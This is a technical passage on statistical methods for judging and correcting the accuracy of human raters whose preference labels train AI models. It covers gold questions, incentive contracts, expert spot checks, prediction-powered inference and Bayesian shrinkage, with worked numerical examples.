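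$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 58% to 92%. As a voting weight, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, that is anything from 0.34 to 2.43.

If the developer keeps only raters who score at least 75%, this one passes, though their true accuracy could easily be below 75%. These are the chances of passing for raters of different true accuracy:

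| True accuracy | Passes with 20 questions | Passes with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | under 1% |
| 70% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99% |

The 20-question test reliably catches people who are nearly guessing, but it is poor at separating 70% raters from 80% raters. If applicants are split evenly between those two groups, the test rejects 39% of them and raises average accuracy from 75% to only 76.6%. With 100 questions, the average rises to 78.5%. A rater would need to score 80% on about 290 questions before the interval excluded 75%.

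Splitting the score by subject makes the estimates even less certain, because each subject has fewer questions. Suppose the same rater got all 15 general knowledge questions right but only 1 of 5 medical ones. The overall score is still 80%, but the interval for their medical accuracy is 4% to 62%. The developer has good reason not to assign this rater questions about drug doses, but very little idea how bad their medical judgment is.

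### How many ratings to give up

Each gold question takes the place of a rating the developer could have used. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) studies this trade-off for numerical estimates such as prices, where each worker may have a consistent bias as well as random errors. One of its methods first uses control questions with known answers to estimate each worker's bias, then removes that bias from the worker's other estimates before combining them.

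A simple case is easy to work out. Suppose each worker answers $\ell$ questions, $k$ of them control questions, and that a worker's random error has variance $\sigma^2$ on every question. The estimate of the worker's bias then has variance $\sigma^2/k$, so each corrected answer has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/k)$. The number of useful answers is proportional to $\ell-k$. The variance of the final averages is therefore proportional to

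$$\frac{1+1/k}{\ell-k}$$

which is smallest when $k=\sqrt{\ell+1}-1$, or roughly the square root of the number of questions. A worker who answers 100 questions should get about 9 control questions, and one who answers 10,000 should get about 99.

The exact number of control questions matters little. With 100 questions in total, using 5 or 20 instead of 9 raises the variance by less than 8%, but using 1 or 50 raises it by about two-thirds.

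Nine control questions are enough to remove much of a worker's bias when each average includes many workers' answers, because the remaining errors tend to cancel out, but they are far too few to decide whether to dismiss someone. Correcting for bias this way also assumes that the bias is the same on control questions as on the others. For example, a rater's taste for confident prose affects judgments of pairs in which the false answer is the confident one, so control questions can measure that effect only if they include such pairs.

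### Correcting, weighting or removing

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared labels from paid lay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with expert gold labels on five language tasks, including recognizing emotion, judging how similar two words are and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The lay labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five. Any fluent reader has most of the knowledge these tasks need, so the result is weak evidence about lay raters who judge drug doses.

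Gold labels can also be used to correct a rater's votes, by filling in the confusion matrix from the Dawid-Skene model directly. Suppose the first answer is correct in 10 of the 20 gold pairs. Our rater gets all 10 of those right, but only 6 of the 10 in which the second answer is correct. To avoid probabilities of zero, we can add one imaginary vote to each cell of the matrix:

| Correct answer | Rater picks the first | Rater picks the second |
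|---|---|---|
| First | 11/12 | 1/12 |
| Second | 5/12 | 7/12 |

A vote for the first answer then multiplies the odds that it is correct by only 2.2, while a vote for the second multiplies its odds by 7. A single accuracy of 80% would multiply the odds by 4 in both cases. The rater's habit of picking the first answer makes votes for it less informative, and the matrix corrects for this without discarding those votes.

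Many projects do something cruder and remove everyone below a threshold. Suppose nine people rate a pair, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other eight 65% of the time, with independent errors:

| Rule | How often the result is right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all nine | 87.5% |
| Only the strong rater | 90.0% |
| Weighted vote of all nine | 92.0% |
| Majority vote of the strong rater and two weak ones | 83.2% |

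Removing all eight weak raters would leave only the strong one, which is better than a simple majority but worse than weighting, because it throws away the evidence from the other eight. In practice, removal can be worse than doing nothing. A weak rater has a 25% chance of scoring at least 75% on 20 gold questions, so about two of the eight will pass by luck. Those two can then outvote the strong rater whenever they agree with each other.

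Weighting is less sensitive to a bad estimate. If the strong rater scored only 16 out of 20 by bad luck, their weight would fall from 2.20 to 1.39, but every verdict of the weighted vote would stay the same as long as the other weights were right.

Removing raters makes more sense than weighting them when they click at random, since their correct weight is zero and they cost money. It also makes more sense when raters copy one another, because weighting treats their votes as independent.

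### Paying raters to pay attention

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping teams, treat accuracy as something raters choose. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that a rater attends to each pair with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. An attentive rater chooses each answer as often as the population would. If 70% of people wrongly believe Jupiter has the most moons, a perfectly attentive rater has a 70% chance of choosing Jupiter. $\eta$ therefore measures how faithfully a rater reports popular opinion, and a rater with an $\eta$ of 1 can still be wrong.

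The developer can't see $\eta$, but can compare the rater's labels with something else. Let $p$ be the probability that an attentive rater prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ the same probability for an expert. The rater and the expert then agree at a rate of

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$ over the pairs. For repeated items, the rate at which raters agree with themselves has the same form, with $\bar c$ replaced by $1-\delta$. Here $\delta$ allows for attentive people who change their minds.

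To see how much the choice of comparison matters, suppose a developer wants to tell a rater who attends to 95% of pairs from one who attends to 80%, with a 5% chance of error each way. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the formulas give roughly these results:

| Compared with | Agreement at 80% attention | Agreement at 95% attention | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions that any attentive rater gets right | 90.0% | 97.5% | 100 |
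| The rater's own earlier answers | 86.0% | 92.8% | 220 |
| An expert, on pairs that split both experts and the public 70 to 30 | 56.4% | 57.6% | 18,000 |

Close comparisons are nearly useless for measuring attention, because careful and careless raters agree with the expert on them almost equally often. Real datasets also contain clearer pairs, but Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 expert-checked items per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. They point out that a company able to afford this for someone producing 1,000 ratings a week could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

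A developer can then tie a rater's pay to the measurement. A bonus contract gives the rater a base payment plus a bonus for passing a test, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the rater's score. The researchers compare each contract with an ideal in which the developer can observe effort directly. With $n$ checks, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the bonus contract and $1/n$ for the linear one. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay, though these rates are only reliable for large $n$.

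The bonus works less well than linear pay because raters adjust their effort to it. As the test becomes more precise, a rater who is well above the pass mark can take less care, until they are just above it, and still expect the bonus. Linear pay rewards extra care at every level. Neither scheme gives raters knowledge they lack, although a large enough reward might persuade them to look something up.

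### Choosing the gold questions

The second paper, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), draws two requirements for gold questions from a similar model. A gold question should have a clear answer, so that a careful rater doesn't fail it because of taste. It should also resemble the ordinary items, so that raters behave the same way on both. The researchers suggest using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

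One proposal is to use an existing reward model to find candidate gold questions. If the model gives one answer a probability $\hat p$ of winning, its certainty is $2|\hat p-1/2|$, which is 0 for an even split and 0.9 when $\hat p$ is 0.95. The most certain pairs become gold questions, perhaps after expert review. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the six, so agreement there isn't evidence about people.

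This method has a serious weakness for factual accuracy, because the certainty of a reward model trained on preferences reflects how people vote rather than which answer is true. In the lay-rater example from the discussion of shared errors, 90% of raters chose correctly on ordinary pairs, while 70% chose the false answer on misleading ones. A reward model that learned those rates would have a certainty of 0.8 on ordinary pairs and 0.4 on misleading ones. The method would therefore select only ordinary pairs as gold questions, and a typical rater would score 90% on them while being right on only 72% of all pairs.

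If 95% of raters shared a misconception about a pair, the pair would have a certainty of 0.9 and enter the answer key with the wrong answer. Only an expert review would catch the mistake.

The researchers tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged nine pairs and chose the safer answer in each. Half of the participants had two gold questions chosen by the reward model, and the other half had the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on a check that looked like the other questions. The table shows accuracy on the other seven pairs:

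| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that hidden gold questions are better than explicit instructions at identifying careful raters. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with 45 people per group and seven pairs each, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points. The explicit instructions also sometimes told people to choose the more harmful answer. One told them to pick a reply recommending ways to hurt a former partner on social media, so anyone who followed the main instruction to choose the safer answer would have failed.

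The experiment didn't test factual knowledge either. In one pair, about a businessman's home address, a rater could decide that giving out the address was less safe without knowing whether it was correct. The answer key for the other seven pairs came from the dataset's preferences, and the researchers used only pairs on which a reward model gave the preferred answer a probability above 90%. The results therefore apply to attentiveness on fairly easy safety judgments.

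### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Repeated items can check a rater's consistency without an answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents apiece, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.

They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to measure one person's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the interval is 58% to 92%, the same as for 16 correct answers on 20 gold questions. With 100 repeats, as in the example above, 80 matches give an interval of 71% to 87%.

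Asking raters to score the same item more than once can reveal problems that attention checks miss. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistency persisted even among raters who passed attention checks. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so developers can't use a questionnaire to predict who will be consistent.

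The paper's finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped without the most inconsistent raters should be read with more caution. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line.

According to the paper's appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, flipped the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent raters changes about 11% of verdicts, and removing the more consistent ones changes over half as many.

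Judgments of these prompts were also unusually easy to change, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

The measure of inconsistency is questionable too, because nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so scoring a mild prompt 20 and a severe one 90 adds more to a person's measured inconsistency than scoring both 90.

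This may partly explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The filter may have favoured strict raters over lenient ones, or penalised people for making distinctions. Repeating identical items would avoid that problem.

### Tests that reward the wrong thing

Screening raters against a developer's answer key can select for people who agree with the developer, as in the screening of InstructGPT's contractors. Testing raters for factual accuracy requires gold labels from outside the research team. Otherwise, an applicant who knows more than the researchers loses points for correct answers where the researchers are mistaken.

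There is little public evidence on how well companies screen raters. Liu, Cai and colleagues say current practice relies on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. They illustrate the problem with an online post by a contractor on the data-labelling platform Outlier, who complained that people were trying to cheat the system, but one post cannot show how common cheating is.

Raters can also get answers from a language model, in which case gold questions measure the model's accuracy. In the experiment with Chinese news claims, GPT-4o was right on 78% of the older claims by itself. A rater who copied its answers would have a 73% chance of scoring at least 75% on 20 gold questions of that kind. Repeated items wouldn't expose the copying if the model gave the same answer each time.

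Gold questions also stop working if raters can recognize them. Raters are more likely to do so when a project reuses a small set of gold questions, or when those questions are much clearer than the ordinary items. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time when careful and 50% when guessing, and is careful on every gold question but on only 40% of the others. Their gold score will be about 90%, while their accuracy on the ratings that reach the reward model will be 66%. Adding more recognizable gold questions would only make the 90% look more certain. Developers can reduce the gap by replacing gold questions regularly and drawing them from the same pool as the ordinary items, including the difficult ones.

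## How far can a few expert checks correct many lay ratings?

Experts spot-check answers that raters have already judged, so raters can't recognize the checked answers and take extra care over them. Spot checks can also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to write a gold question about. But experts are expensive, so most projects can check only a small fraction of their ratings.

Suppose lay raters have judged 10,000 answers and marked 80% of them as correct. Experts then check a random 200:

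| Lay verdict | Expert says correct | Expert says wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Rejected | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The experts find 128 of the 200 correct, so the corrected rate is 64% instead of 80%. Lay raters misjudged 48 answers, or 24%. Their overall rate is off by only 16 points because the 8 correct answers they rejected offset 8 of the 40 incorrect ones they accepted.

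### Choosing which answers to check

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate because every answer has the same chance of selection. On average, it contains each kind of error, including those nobody suspects, in the same proportion as the full set.

Random checks use much of the experts' time to confirm easy answers, but sending experts only the answers on which lay raters disagreed would miss the errors that raters share. In the earlier example, where lay raters were usually wrong on the misleading 30% of pairs, three raters would split on 38% of all pairs. Even if an expert settled every split correctly, 10% of all pairs would still have the wrong label, because all three raters chose the false answer and the expert never saw it. These errors would make up one in six unanimous verdicts.

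Some projects review the answers that workers disputed or rejected, plus some of the rest. For *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (2024), which looked for words that have no equivalent in another language, a bilingual expert reviewed the answers on which workers hadn't fully agreed. The expert also reviewed some words with unanimous answers, amounting to 10% of the list. For *QAMPARI* (2022), a collection of questions that each have many answers, 24 crowdworkers checked 30,259 answers against Wikipedia. The researchers then reviewed all the answers the workers had marked incorrect and 5% of those marked correct.

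Unequal sampling of this kind gives a badly wrong estimate if the developer simply averages the results. Applied to the 10,000 answers, the *QAMPARI* scheme would have experts check 400 accepted answers and all 2,000 rejected ones. At the error rates in the table, they would find 300 and 400 of these correct, which is only 29% of the 2,400 they checked. The solution is to divide each result by the answer's chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

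$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the expert finds answer $i$ correct and 0 if not. Each accepted answer that an expert checked now counts as 20 answers, and each rejected one counts as one. The estimate is $(300\times20+400)/10{,}000$, or 64% again. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this method, called inverse probability weighting, to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

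The method works as long as every answer has some chance of being selected for an expert check. If experts checked only rejected answers, they would find that lay raters had wrongly rejected 400 of them. The developer would then raise the estimate from 80% to 84%, further from the truth.

Developers can use the same weighting to sample by subject. Suppose 9,000 of the answers are about general knowledge and 1,000 are about medicine, and experts would find 66% and 46% of them correct, respectively. A random 200 would include only about 20 medical answers, so the medical figure would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Checking 100 answers from each subject cuts that margin to 10 points. A plain average of the two results would give 56%, so the developer weights them by the size of each subject to get $0.9\times66\%+0.1\times46\%=64\%$. This overall figure is less precise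 than one from a random 200, with a margin of 8.4 points instead of 6.7.

Neyman allocation, a survey research method, is useful when only the overall figure matters. It gives more checks to groups where the errors vary more. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, recommends it for choosing which items to send to human experts. The gain can be tiny. In the example, the best split of 200 checks is 162 accepted answers and 38 rejected ones, almost the same as the 160 and 40 in the random sample.

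Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply a similar idea to single items, favouring those for which a model's prediction is uncertain. If the measure of uncertainty is wrong, the results can be worse than those from a plain random sample, as Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) point out in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. Suppose a developer with three raters per pair treats unanimous votes as nearly certain and checks them at a twentieth of the rate of split votes. Given the misleading pairs, estimating the majority's accuracy to the same precision would take nearly four times as many checks as random sampling. Even the best allocation of checks between unanimous and split votes would have saved only about 8% of the checks. Li and colleagues blend uncertainty-based sampling with random sampling, relying less on the uncertainty scores when they are less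 trustworthy.

### Prediction-powered inference

The 64% estimate could have come from the experts alone, but the other 9,800 lay ratings can make it more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many cheap predictions with a few gold labels. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, but lay ratings can take their place. If $F_i$ is 1 when lay raters accepted answer $i$ and 0 when they rejected it, and experts checked $n$ of the $N$ answers, the estimate is

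$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}(Y_i-F_i)$$

The first term is the lay acceptance rate, 0.80. The second is the average correction the experts made, $(128-160)/200=-0.16$. The second term removes the bias in the lay ratings on average, however large that bias is.

The method's name, PPI, is recent, but Mozer shows that for an average, its formula is the same as that of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians published in 1976.

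The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-F}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_F}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-F}$ is the variance of the corrections and $\sigma^2_F$ is the variance of the lay ratings. In the example, the margin is 6.5 points, hardly better than the 6.7 from the experts' labels alone. Lay raters make so many mistakes that the corrections vary almost as much as the expert labels do.

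Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a number $\lambda$ that controls how much the predictions count:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}F_i\right),\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the lay ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The value $\lambda^*$ gives the smallest margin of error. In the example, the covariance is $0.60-0.64\times0.80=0.088$ and the variance of the lay ratings is 0.16, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.54.

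The bracket is the difference between the lay acceptance rates in the full set of answers and in the sample. Here lay raters accepted 80% of both, so the bracket equals zero and every $\lambda$ gives 64%. Suppose the random sample had contained 170 accepted answers instead of 160, and experts had found 133 of the 200 correct, or 66.5%. Accepted answers are more often correct, so having too many of them in the sample would have raised the experts' figure. The tuned method would have subtracted $0.54\times0.05$, lowering the estimate to 63.8%.

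These are the margins of error for the original example:

| Method | Margin of error | Equivalent number of expert checks |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 6.7 points | 200 |
| PPI | 6.5 points | 212 |
| Tuned PPI | 5.9 points | 252 |

With the tuned method, the 10,000 lay ratings add roughly as much information as 50 more expert checks. This number depends on the correlation $\rho$ between lay and expert verdicts, which is $0.088/(0.48\times0.40)$, or about 0.46. When $N$ is large, the equivalent total number of checks is $n/(1-\rho^2)$. Collecting a million lay ratings instead of 10,000 would add only about as much information as one more check. For 200 checks to be as informative as 400, the correlation would have to be at least 0.71.

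Savings in practice have been modest. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used a nearly identical method to combine automatic scores for summaries and answers with crowdworkers' judgments. It reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same scores could guarantee a larger saving.

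Tuning $\lambda$ can also add error, because the developer has to estimate it from the same few expert labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that tuning is no worse than using the gold labels alone only when there are enough of them, although Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe their method as essentially never worse. For normally distributed data with $n$ expert labels, the correlation has to exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, or $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ if the developer estimates $\lambda$ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other. As a rough guide for yes-or-no labels, a correlation of 0.46 meets the stricter condition with 14 expert checks, while a correlation of 0.1 needs just over 200.

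Splitting the gold labels in half is safer when there are few of them. In Mani and colleagues' experiment on protein data, the version without splitting produced intervals that were too narrow. With 20 gold labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time.

A more serious mistake is to apply one overall correction to groups in which lay raters make different errors. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment on writing style, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious texts and 2.2% of the authoritative ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%. With equal numbers of each, the average correction is 13.9 points. Adding it to both crowdworker rates gives 21.0% for cautious texts and 16.1% for authoritative ones, so the authoritative texts still look more accurate, although the researchers found errors in about twice as many of them.

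Mozer proves that more gold labels can't reduce this kind of bias. The remedy is to compute a separate correction for each group. A developer comparing two assistants therefore needs expert checks on both, particularly if one sounds more confident.

### Correcting individual labels

Knowing that 64% of the answers are correct doesn't identify which ones. The 200 checks directly fix 48 wrong labels. Among the other 9,800 answers, an accepted one has a 75% chance of being correct and a rejected one has a 20% chance. The best guess for each is still the lay raters' label, so about 2,350 labels remain wrong.

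Expert checks can improve the labels of unchecked answers only if they change how much the developer trusts particular raters or types of vote. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) cites a method by Hung and colleagues (2015) that saves experts' time by having them review only part of the crowd's work while keeping quality high.

A simple way to correct lay ratings with a few expert checks is to fix the expert labels inside a Dawid-Skene model. For each item an expert has checked, the developer sets $q_{ik}$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $k$, to 1 for the expert's label and 0 for the others, and the E-step does not change those values. The M-step then counts the item like any other when it updates the raters' confusion matrices. If an expert confirms that Saturn has the most moons, the rater who chose Saturn gets credit for 1 correct answer instead of 0.80,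 and the two who chose Jupiter each get 0 instead of 0.20.

A few fixed expert labels can have little effect on a model's estimate of rater accuracy when most pairs have only lay ratings. In the example of misleading pairs, lay raters were right 72% of the time, but their agreement with one another made them look 85% accurate. Suppose a rater has judged 1,000 pairs and the model estimates that 850 of those judgments are correct. Experts check 20 of the pairs and find 14 correct judgments, where the model had estimated 17. The rater's estimated accuracy falls only from 85% to 84.7%, because the model's mistaken estimates for the other 980 pairs still count. The developer can avoid this by estimating the raters' accuracy from the checked pairs alone, though 20 pairs are too few for a reliable figure on one person.

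Expert labels have much more influence when they resolve an ambiguity in the votes. Suppose questions about moon counts form a separate type, and the votes fit equally well whether raters are right 30% or 70% of the time. An expert then finds that six of nine raters chose the wrong answer on one of these questions. That result is $(0.7/0.3)^3$, or about 12.7, times as likely if their accuracy is 30%. A second check with the same result raises the odds to about 160 to 1. The model can then reverse its conclusions on every question about moon counts. This works only if the developer can identify the type without knowing the answers, and if raters' accuracy is similar on all questions of that type.

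### Choosing the next item

The simplest rule is to check the item the model is least certain about. An item with a probability of 0.5 for each answer comes first, and the moons question, where Saturn has a probability of 0.80, comes later.

A more careful rule asks how much a check would teach the model about all the other items. The model's total uncertainty is $H=-\sum_i\sum_k q_{ik}\ln q_{ik}$. For each candidate item, the developer fixes each possible label in turn, runs EM again and records the uncertainty that remains. The expected gain from checking item $i$ is

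$$G_i=H-\sum_k q_{ik}H_{i=k}$$

where $H_{i=k}$ is the total uncertainty after an expert gives item $i$ the label $k$. The rule favours items judged by people whose accuracy is in doubt and who have rated many other items. It is also slow. With 10,000 unchecked items and two possible labels, choosing a single item takes 20,000 runs of EM, so a developer would usually consider only a shortlist.

Both rules depend on the model's probabilities, which are least reliable where most raters share a mistake. In the earlier example, 18 of 25 raters chose the false answer, and a calculation that assumed independent errors gave odds of over 30,000 to 1 in favour of that answer. At those odds, the model's expected information gain from an expert check would be almost zero, even though the result would show that its estimates of the raters were badly wrong. It therefore makes sense to reserve some expert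 checks for randomly chosen items, whatever rule selects the rest. The random checks also provide an unbiased estimate of how many labels are still wrong.

### A few good labels or many weak ones

So far, the lay ratings have been free because the developer already had them. A developer planning a new dataset has to divide the budget between lay ratings and expert checks. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice by training Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized language model, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard test questions. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents, and trained the model first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones.

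They tried many ways of dividing each budget. These are the best results, averaged over three sets of questions on which guessing would score 50%:

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a very small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because a few dozen correct labels weren't enough to train the model. A mixture worked best at middle budgets, and buying only correct labels worked best at large ones. At $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels has roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money went to weak labels.

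Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the items the model was least sure about after training on the weak labels. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and didn't change at the other budgets. Results varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, 256 correct labels were enough to draw out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, though OpenAI may have already trained it on similar questions, which would make the comparison less fair. Still, the comparison suggests that as models improve, buying correct labels becomes the better choice at smaller budgets.

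The weak labels in the main experiments came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, not from people. The researchers had trained it on 8,000 correct labels for each task. At their prices, those labels would have cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget, but the budgets don't include this cost. Leaving it out is fair if the model stands in for lay raters, who already have their own knowledge. But a small model trained on correct answers may make very different mistakes from a person who trusts confident prose.

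This difference could change the best mixture. If lay raters consistently prefer assertive answers, 1,200 of their labels could train a model to have the same bias, and 135 expert labels would then have to correct it. Adding more weak labels would strengthen the bias. The experiment doesn't show how many expert labels the correction would take, so the budgets in the table are a poor guide to spending on human raters. The general pattern, in which weak labels help most when money is short, seems more likely to hold for human raters.

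### When experts disagree

All the calculations about the 10,000 answers have treated the expert's verdict as the truth. Chaganty and colleagues' formula allows for disagreement. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance between answers in the share of experts who would approve them, and $\sigma_a^2$ the average variance between experts judging the same answer. If $m$ experts check each of $n$ answers, the variance of the estimated average is

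$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_f^2+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose two experts would disagree on 22.5% of the answers, as the physicians did in HealthBench. Then $\sigma_a^2$ is half of that, or 0.1125, and $\sigma_f^2$ is about 0.118. A budget of 200 checks gives a margin of error of 6.7 points if one expert checks each of 200 answers, and 8.2 points if two experts check each of 100. For estimating an average, checking more answers is therefore better than asking for second opinions.

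Disagreement among experts also limits how much the lay ratings can add. The estimate of about 50 extra checks already accounts for this, because the disagreement lowers the experts' correlation with lay raters. But even if lay ratings perfectly predicted the share of experts who would approve each answer, they would only about double the value of the 200 checks. Chaganty and colleagues found a similar limit with crowdworkers, whose judgments of the same answer varied nearly as much as correctness varied between answers.

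More checks reduce the effect of random disagreement, but they don't remove the bias from expert errors. If experts are wrong 13% of the time, independently of the lay raters, the formula for faulty answer keys gives a true share of correct answers of $(0.64-0.13)/(1-0.26)$, or 69%. With an expert error rate of 5%, it is 66%. Experts who share a misconception with the lay raters would also bias the figure, and comparing the two groups wouldn't reveal it.

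A single expert's verdict is least reliable when it contradicts the lay raters. Experts rejected 40 of the 160 sampled answers that lay raters had accepted. If the experts' error rate is 13%, about 84% of the 160 answers were correct, and about 17 of the 40 rejections were wrong. An answer that lay raters accepted and an expert rejected would then have a 44% chance of being correct. At an error rate of 5%, the chance is 16%. When the expert and the lay raters both accept an answer, it is correct at least 97% of the time at either error rate.

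Second opinions are therefore most useful on the 48 answers where the expert overruled the lay raters. If a second expert independently also rejects an answer that the lay raters accepted, the chance that it was correct falls from 44% to 10%. A developer who can't afford second opinions can add the expert to the Dawid-Skene model as another rater instead of treating the expert's label as certain. Five lay raters who are each right 60% of the time could then outvote an expert who is right 87% of the time.

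Changing the task may reduce disagreement more cheaply than hiring more experts. Chaganty and colleagues compared asking crowdworkers to rate a summary from 1 to 3 with asking them to edit it until it was good, using the amount of editing as the score. Editing reduced disagreement, relative to the real differences between summaries, by almost two-thirds, but it cost about 40 cents per summary instead of 15. Asking an expert to correct an answer's factual errors might have a similar benefit and would also record what was wrong.

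## Can ratings from ordinary users be weighted the same way?

Most users rate too few answers for a developer to estimate their individual accuracy. One example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four votes each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one may cover a whole office, and one person may have several.

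The votes also rarely overlap, because visitors write their own prompts. Usually only one person judges a particular pair of answers, so there are no other votes on that pair to compare using the Dawid-Skene model. A paid project can assign the same pair to three raters or add gold questions, but ordinary users decide what to ask and whether to rate the answer.

Users' decisions about when to rate skew the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot in commercial use, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and press it when they get a final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The 2026 description of *compar:IA*, the French government's version of the arena, similarly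 notes that self-selection and the mix of users influence the votes.

Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't tell whether the reply is right. If they learn later that it was wrong, they're unlikely to change their rating.

### Shrinking a short record towards the average

Suppose experts have checked three of a user's ratings and found all three correct. The raw estimate of that user's accuracy is 100%, which would give their ratings infinite weight. The solution, as with newcomers in the Dawid-Skene model, is to pull the estimate towards the group's average.

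The Beta distribution is a convenient way to do this. A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has an average of $a/(a+b)$ and counts like $a$ correct ratings and $b$ incorrect ones that the user has already made. After $s$ correct ratings out of $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}$$

With a Beta(6,4) prior, a new user starts at 60%. Three correct ratings out of three raise the estimate to $9/13$, or 69%. Here are some other records, with the voting weight $\ln(\hat p/(1-\hat p))$ for each:

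| Checked ratings | Raw accuracy | Estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 of 3 correct | 100% | 69% | 0.81 |
| 0 of 3 correct | 0% | 46% | −0.15 |
| 24 of 30 correct | 80% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 240 of 300 correct | 80% | 79% | 1.35 |

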